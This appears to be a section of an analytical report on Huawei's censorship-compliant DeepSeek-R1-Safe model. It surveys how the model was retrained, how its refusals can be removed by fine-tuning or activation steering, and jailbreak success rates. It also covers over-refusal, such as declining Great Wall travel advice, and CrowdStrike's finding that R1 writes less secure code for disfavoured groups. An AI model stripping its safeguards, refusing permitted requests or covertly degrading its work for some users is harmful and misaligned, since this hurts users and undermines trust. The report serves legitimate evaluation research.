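TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* suggested that Huawei had "succeeded where DeepSeek failed", referring to DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. The same report, as summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical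 issues*, said that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference (running a finished model).

Post-training is a much smaller job than pre-training. If each of China Unicom's 50,000 examples ran to 18,000 tokens, about the length of R1's reasoning on the hardest problems, one pass through them would cover 0.9 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train R1's base model. Reinforcement learning adds work because the model has to write its own answers, but the job is still small enough that it can succeed on a system too slow or unreliable for months of pre-training.

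Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* listed the reported causes of the R2 failure as unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. Connection speed matters because a large model must be split across chips that constantly exchange results. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that Nvidia's own connection technology was more than ten times as fast as the standard one used with the Ascend 910C. Huawei has since developed a faster connection.

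There is now better evidence that post-training works on Ascend. In 2026 the Shenzhen city government announced that Huawei and three research institutions had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Tom's Hardware objected that the announcement included no benchmarks or efficiency figures. In July one of the partners, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, published both in *SLAI T-Rex*.

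The researchers found that the chips initially spent 52% of their working time on communication. After they reorganised the work and rewrote key software, training used 34.22% of the chips' theoretical computing power, up from 11.67%. V4-Pro's average score on planning problems rose from 70.2% to 77.3%, with little loss on most general tests. In a separate run on V4-Flash, a smaller model in the same family, 128 chips completed 800 training steps, and no step failed.

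This makes Huawei's 2025 account more believable, at least for fine-tuning. The Shenzhen researchers left reinforcement learning for future work, whereas Huawei and Zhejiang University said they had already done it on Ascend.

The evidence is mixed on whether Ascend chips were also used to pre-train a leading model, DeepSeek's V4. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* stated that DeepSeek still trained the model on Nvidia chips, and cited a report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr that a move to Ascend had contributed to its delay. Quartz (2026) reported that Huawei's processors were used in the training, but that the split between Huawei and Nvidia was unknown.

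### Whether the training can be undone

In February 2025, seven months before Huawei's announcement, the American AI search company Perplexity retrained R1 to give factual answers on subjects that China censors. It called the result R1 1776 and published the weights. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, experts identified about 300 such subjects, and Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on 40,000 prompts about them, paired with factual answers and reasoning in R1's style.

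Perplexity tested both models on 1,000 prompts about censored subjects. Its judges, a mixture of people and AI models, rated about 85% of R1's responses as censored and none of R1 1776's. Perplexity chose the questions and the judges, so the exact zero should be treated with some caution, but there is little doubt that the change was large. *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, in The Decoder, pointed out that the company has not disclosed where the answers and reasoning in its training data came from. R1 1776 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 80.96% for R1, and the two models differed by a few tenths of a point on three other language and mathematics tests. Perplexity needed roughly as many examples to make R1 answer political questions as China Unicom used to make it safer by Chinese standards, and neither round of retraining did much harm to its reasoning.

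Research on the internal workings of such models helps explain why the change takes so few resources. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) studied three distilled versions of R1. The models skipped their usual reasoning in 60% to 75% of cases on subjects sensitive in China, compared with at most about 5% for other harmful requests. Often they went straight to an answer close to the government's position instead of refusing.

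Cyberey and Evans also found that this behaviour corresponds to a measurable pattern in the model's internal activity. They could restore the reasoning without retraining by weakening the pattern while the model was running. One model then gave reasons why the Tiananmen Square crackdown is taboo, a subject it had previously refused to discuss, so the training had suppressed the information without erasing it. A similar intervention also worked on ordinary safety refusals in eight other open-weight models, from families including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, cutting the refusal rate for harmful requests to below 10% in most tests. Strengthening the pattern made the models refuse harmless requests.

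Both projects predate DeepSeek-R1-Safe, and Cyberey and Evans worked with much smaller models. The partners' reinforcement learning may also have made the refusals harder to remove than fine-tuning alone would have, though such training usually includes a penalty that discourages large departures from the starting model. Still, anyone with a model's weights can retrain it or alter its internal activity as it runs, and no step in the README appears designed to prevent either. The same weakness affects any open-weight model whose developer relies on trained refusals, including refusals to discuss Taiwan's status or explain how to make a weapon.

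Few people would have a reason to undo the retraining, because the original R1 and R1 1776 are both still free to download. The most likely users of DeepSeek-R1-Safe are companies in China that need a model that can pass the state's tests, and they would want to keep its refusals.

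## What the published tests show and what they leave out

Huawei's own figures appear to be the only published measurements of DeepSeek-R1-Safe. The project's README gives no scores. But independent researchers have tested the original R1 and other Chinese models on political questions, so R1's behaviour before the retraining is fairly well understood.

### Huawei's figures

The safety figures are defence success rates, meaning the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives no harmful answer.

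| What Huawei measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Plainly worded harmful prompts in 14 categories | Nearly 100% |
| Disguised prompts, such as role-play or coded text | More than 40% |
| Overall defence | 83% |
| Lead over Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the original R1 | 8% to 15% |
| Loss on general benchmarks, compared with R1 | Less than 1% |

The AI Track names the general benchmarks as MMLU, GSM8K and C-Eval. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has grade-school math problems, and C-Eval has exam questions in Chinese. Jackson describes the third benchmark as a test of "counterfactual text generation", which does not fit C-Eval. The three benchmarks are easy for R1, which solves about 80% of the problems in a hard math competition. A model could lose some reasoning ability and still do well on grade-school problems.

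The result on disguised prompts is probably a real improvement. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, R1 avoided unsafe replies 14% of the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested R1-0528, an update of R1, with a common jailbreaking technique. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models. These tests used different prompts from Huawei's, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. But even by Huawei's count, more than half of the disguised requests may have succeeded.

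Huawei has not explained how it calculated the overall 83%. If it is a weighted average of 100% on plain prompts and 40% on disguised ones, the weight $w$ on plain prompts satisfies

$$100w + 40(1-w) = 83$$

so $w$ is about 0.72. With equal numbers of plain and disguised prompts, the same model would score 70%, and with nine plain prompts for every disguised one it would score 94%. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the mix of prompts, which the tester chooses.

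The lead over other models is also smaller than one might expect from "nearly 100%". The other models scored between 68% and 75% if Huawei meant percentage points, or between 72% and 77% if it meant relative percentages. If the original R1 scored 68%, the lowest of these figures, on the same mix of prompts, and resisted disguised prompts no better than the new model, it must already have defended against at least 79% of the plain ones. Retraining would then have improved the result on plain prompts by at most about 21 points.

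### Why "nearly 100%" is not a political score

Several news outlets presented the highest figure as a measure of political censorship. Gizmodo wrote that the model was nearly 100% successful in preventing discussion of politically sensitive matters, and Business Today (2025) gave the figure for "politically sensitive content". In Huawei's statement, as quoted by Reuters, the figure also covers other kinds of harm.

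A pooled score can hide a weak category. If the 14 categories were equal in size and only one was political, a model that failed half of the political prompts and no others would still score 96.4%. DeepSeek-R1-Safe may well fail fewer political prompts than that, but the published figure doesn't show whether it does.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes separating political refusals from refusals of dangerous requests by removing the political content from prompts and measuring the refusal rate again. If the rate falls, the political content probably caused some of the refusals. Huawei has published no comparison of this kind.

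### What Huawei did not publish

Several missing details affect what the scores mean:

- The test questions. Outsiders cannot judge how hard they were or check for overlap with the training data.
- The number of questions. If the model passed all of 20 political prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 300 prompts, the limit would be about 1%.
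- Separate results for Chinese and English. The original R1 behaved very differently in the two languages.
- The rate of over-refusal. A model that refused every question would score 100% for defence but fail the Chinese standard.
- The type of response. Both a refusal and a recital of the government's position could count as a successful defence.

The weights are public, so an outside team could measure all of this, but none has, probably in part because the hardware is expensive.

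### How the original R1 answered political questions

R1 already censored a great deal before Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence. They took 96 sensitive topics from the news organisation China Digital Times, which keeps an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They then had GPT-4.1 write 30 questions in English on each topic. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

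The researchers had also collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases. In the other 97.3%, it skipped its chain of thought and gave a stock answer favourable to China. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China and that reunification would surely come.

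Naseh and colleagues chose the 10,030 prompts because R1 censored them, so the prompts can't be used to measure how often R1 censors political questions in general. They are more useful for comparing models and languages. R1 censored 99.6% of the prompts when they were translated into Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, censored only 13.4% of the English versions. The selection exaggerates the gap between the two models, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because R1 also had high rates on the separate set of 2,880 questions. R1's post-training probably made it much more inclined to give official answers.

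China Unicom's test in Chinese supports the same conclusion. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* reports that R1 refused 94% of risky questions in the category for socialist values but only 32% of risky questions about discrimination. R1 gave no harmful answers in either category. The values category is broader than politics, so 94% is not a purely political score either. Still, retraining had much more room to increase refusals on discrimination than on values.

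R1 did worse on the multiple-choice part of the same test, choosing the right option for only 65% of the values questions, compared with V3's 92%. In one published example, R1 was asked whether posting "evidence" that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines counts as inciting separatism. It recited China's claim to the reef instead of choosing yes or no, which suggests that political ignorance does not fully explain the low score. If such replies were scored as errors, part of R1's large gain on separatism after China Unicom retrained it may have come from learning to answer in the required format.

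### Refusals, evasions and official answers in other models

In a peer-reviewed 2026 study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. In most cases they put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations.

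In Chinese, the refusal rates were 60% for BaiChuan, about 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, the highest rate in the study. Some inaccurate answers from Chinese models denied that a well-known dissident was a democracy activist, and others described internet controls without mentioning the Great Firewall. One model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

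Pan and Xu also found a clear case of over-refusal. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

The 36% refusal rate is hard to reconcile with the 2.7% in *R1dacted*, where nearly all the censored replies were stock answers. The studies used different questions, and Pan and Xu reached the models through APIs (connections for other software), where a company can add its own filters. They identify the system they tested only as "DeepSeek", so it may not have been R1. The difference is a good reason not to measure censorship by refusals alone.

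*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models often evaded questions without refusing, by redirecting users to official channels or giving heavily qualified replies. Such replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, so counting only refusals would underestimate the restrictions in Chinese.

CAISI instead measured how often models repeated official narratives. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. For V3.1, a later DeepSeek model, the rate was 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. R1-0528 agreed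 with about 26% of the party's talking points on an expanded set of questions in Chinese.

These percentages are much lower than those in *R1dacted* because CAISI counted individual talking points, while Naseh and colleagues counted whole replies. CAISI has a political interest in the result. The US commerce secretary used the September release to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI's general finding agrees with the academic studies.

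It is harder to establish how much of this behaviour results from regulation. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused least. However, the study was observational, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

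Training data is another possible cause. According to Fortune (2026), researchers writing in *Nature* studied Chinese state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, and found that several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. A model can therefore pick up official language without any developer intending it. But this does not explain why R1 censored so much more than V3, since both started from the same base model.

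### Filters around the model

Tests of a public chatbot measure the company's filters as well as the model. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined the filters separately by intercepting the data that five Chinese chatbots sent to the researchers' browser. They asked 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each.

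DeepSeek's website, which was running V3 in this test, blocked 28 of the questions in English and 30 in Simplified Chinese at least once. Sometimes it did so before the model had written anything, and sometimes it sent most of an answer and then replaced it with an error message. It consistently blocked answers to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because they contained Xi Jinping's name.

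The blocks on incoming questions were almost perfectly consistent, but the blocks on answers varied from one attempt to the next. Huawei and Zhejiang University worked from the weights alone, so *R1dacted* describes their starting point better than a test of DeepSeek's website does.

### Safer in Chinese than in English

For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), Ying, Zheng and colleagues wrote 3,100 test cases based on the 31 risks in the Chinese standard and ran them in both languages. Their "attack success rate" is the percentage of replies that the judges, mostly other AI models, rated unsafe. The table covers questions without jailbreaks.

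| Category | R1, Chinese | R1, English | V3, Chinese | V3, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 14.8 | 59.5 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Discrimination | 27.3 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Commercial violations | 28.0 | 69.0 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Other people's rights | 19.7 | 66.1 | 6.1 | 9.4 |

Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 points between the languages across two models, but the gap was 39.8 points for R1 and only 3.6 for V3. Under jailbreaks, R1's rates in the two languages were much closer, typically 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English.

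The high English rate for socialist values seems to contradict *R1dacted*, where R1 gave official answers to most sensitive questions in English. This is probably because the studies tested different things. *R1dacted* excluded any question that other models classified as harmful, whereas the values category in the Chinese standard includes terrorism, violence and pornography. R1 could therefore give the official position on Taiwan and still help with a violent request.

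The language of the test may matter as much to Huawei's results as the share of disguised prompts. Averaged over the four categories, R1 gave safe replies to about 78% of the plain questions in Chinese but only 38% in English. If Huawei tested mostly in Chinese, the retrained model's high score would be little evidence that retraining fixed R1's greater weakness in English.

### Side effects that general benchmarks miss

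Training a model to censor one subject can change how it handles others. Naseh and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few censored answers about Taiwan. When the training data included 30 censored answers, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other Chinese political subjects and sometimes skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions.

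This barely showed in the benchmarks. The model trained on censored answers scored 81.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 84.6% for a model trained on none, and 43.4% on advanced science questions, compared with 41.9%. Refusals were even easier to teach than official answers. After training on ten refusals, the model censored 98.5% of the Taiwan questions, compared with 82% after training on ten randomly chosen official answers.

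The security company CrowdStrike reported a more surprising side effect in R1 itself. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase in its instructions about who the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions, using the raw weights without outside filters.

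When CrowdStrike added no phrase to its coding prompts, 19% of R1's replies contained vulnerable code. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of requests for code for the Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a plan for the whole program in its chain of thought.

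CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model on something narrow causes bad behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to favour the party's positions might have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which could then have affected its code. CrowdStrike said it lacked the information to confirm the cause.

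Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked its most striking results. The 27.2% figure comes from one very specific phrase. Each version produced 250 replies, so 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Chance alone would rarely produce such a difference in a single comparison, but CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons. The size of the typical effect is difficult to judge without the full results.

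Two other details weaken the political explanation. According to news coverage of CrowdStrike's earlier results, listed in OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), the groups that received worse code included the Islamic State. Developers in many countries train models to treat that group with caution, so R1 may write worse code for any group it associates with danger. CrowdStrike also found the effect, often stronger, in a distilled version of R1 based on Meta's Llama. Naseh and colleagues had found that this model censored only 0.15% of their prompts, although Cyberey and Evans found much more censorship in other distilled versions.

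No one appears to have repeated CrowdStrike's test on DeepSeek-R1-Safe. The model's additional training on political content could have strengthened the effect, reduced it or left it unchanged. MMLU, GSM8K and C-Eval would not show which, because none of them tests code written for a named group. CrowdStrike advised companies to test a coding model in the setting where they plan to use it.
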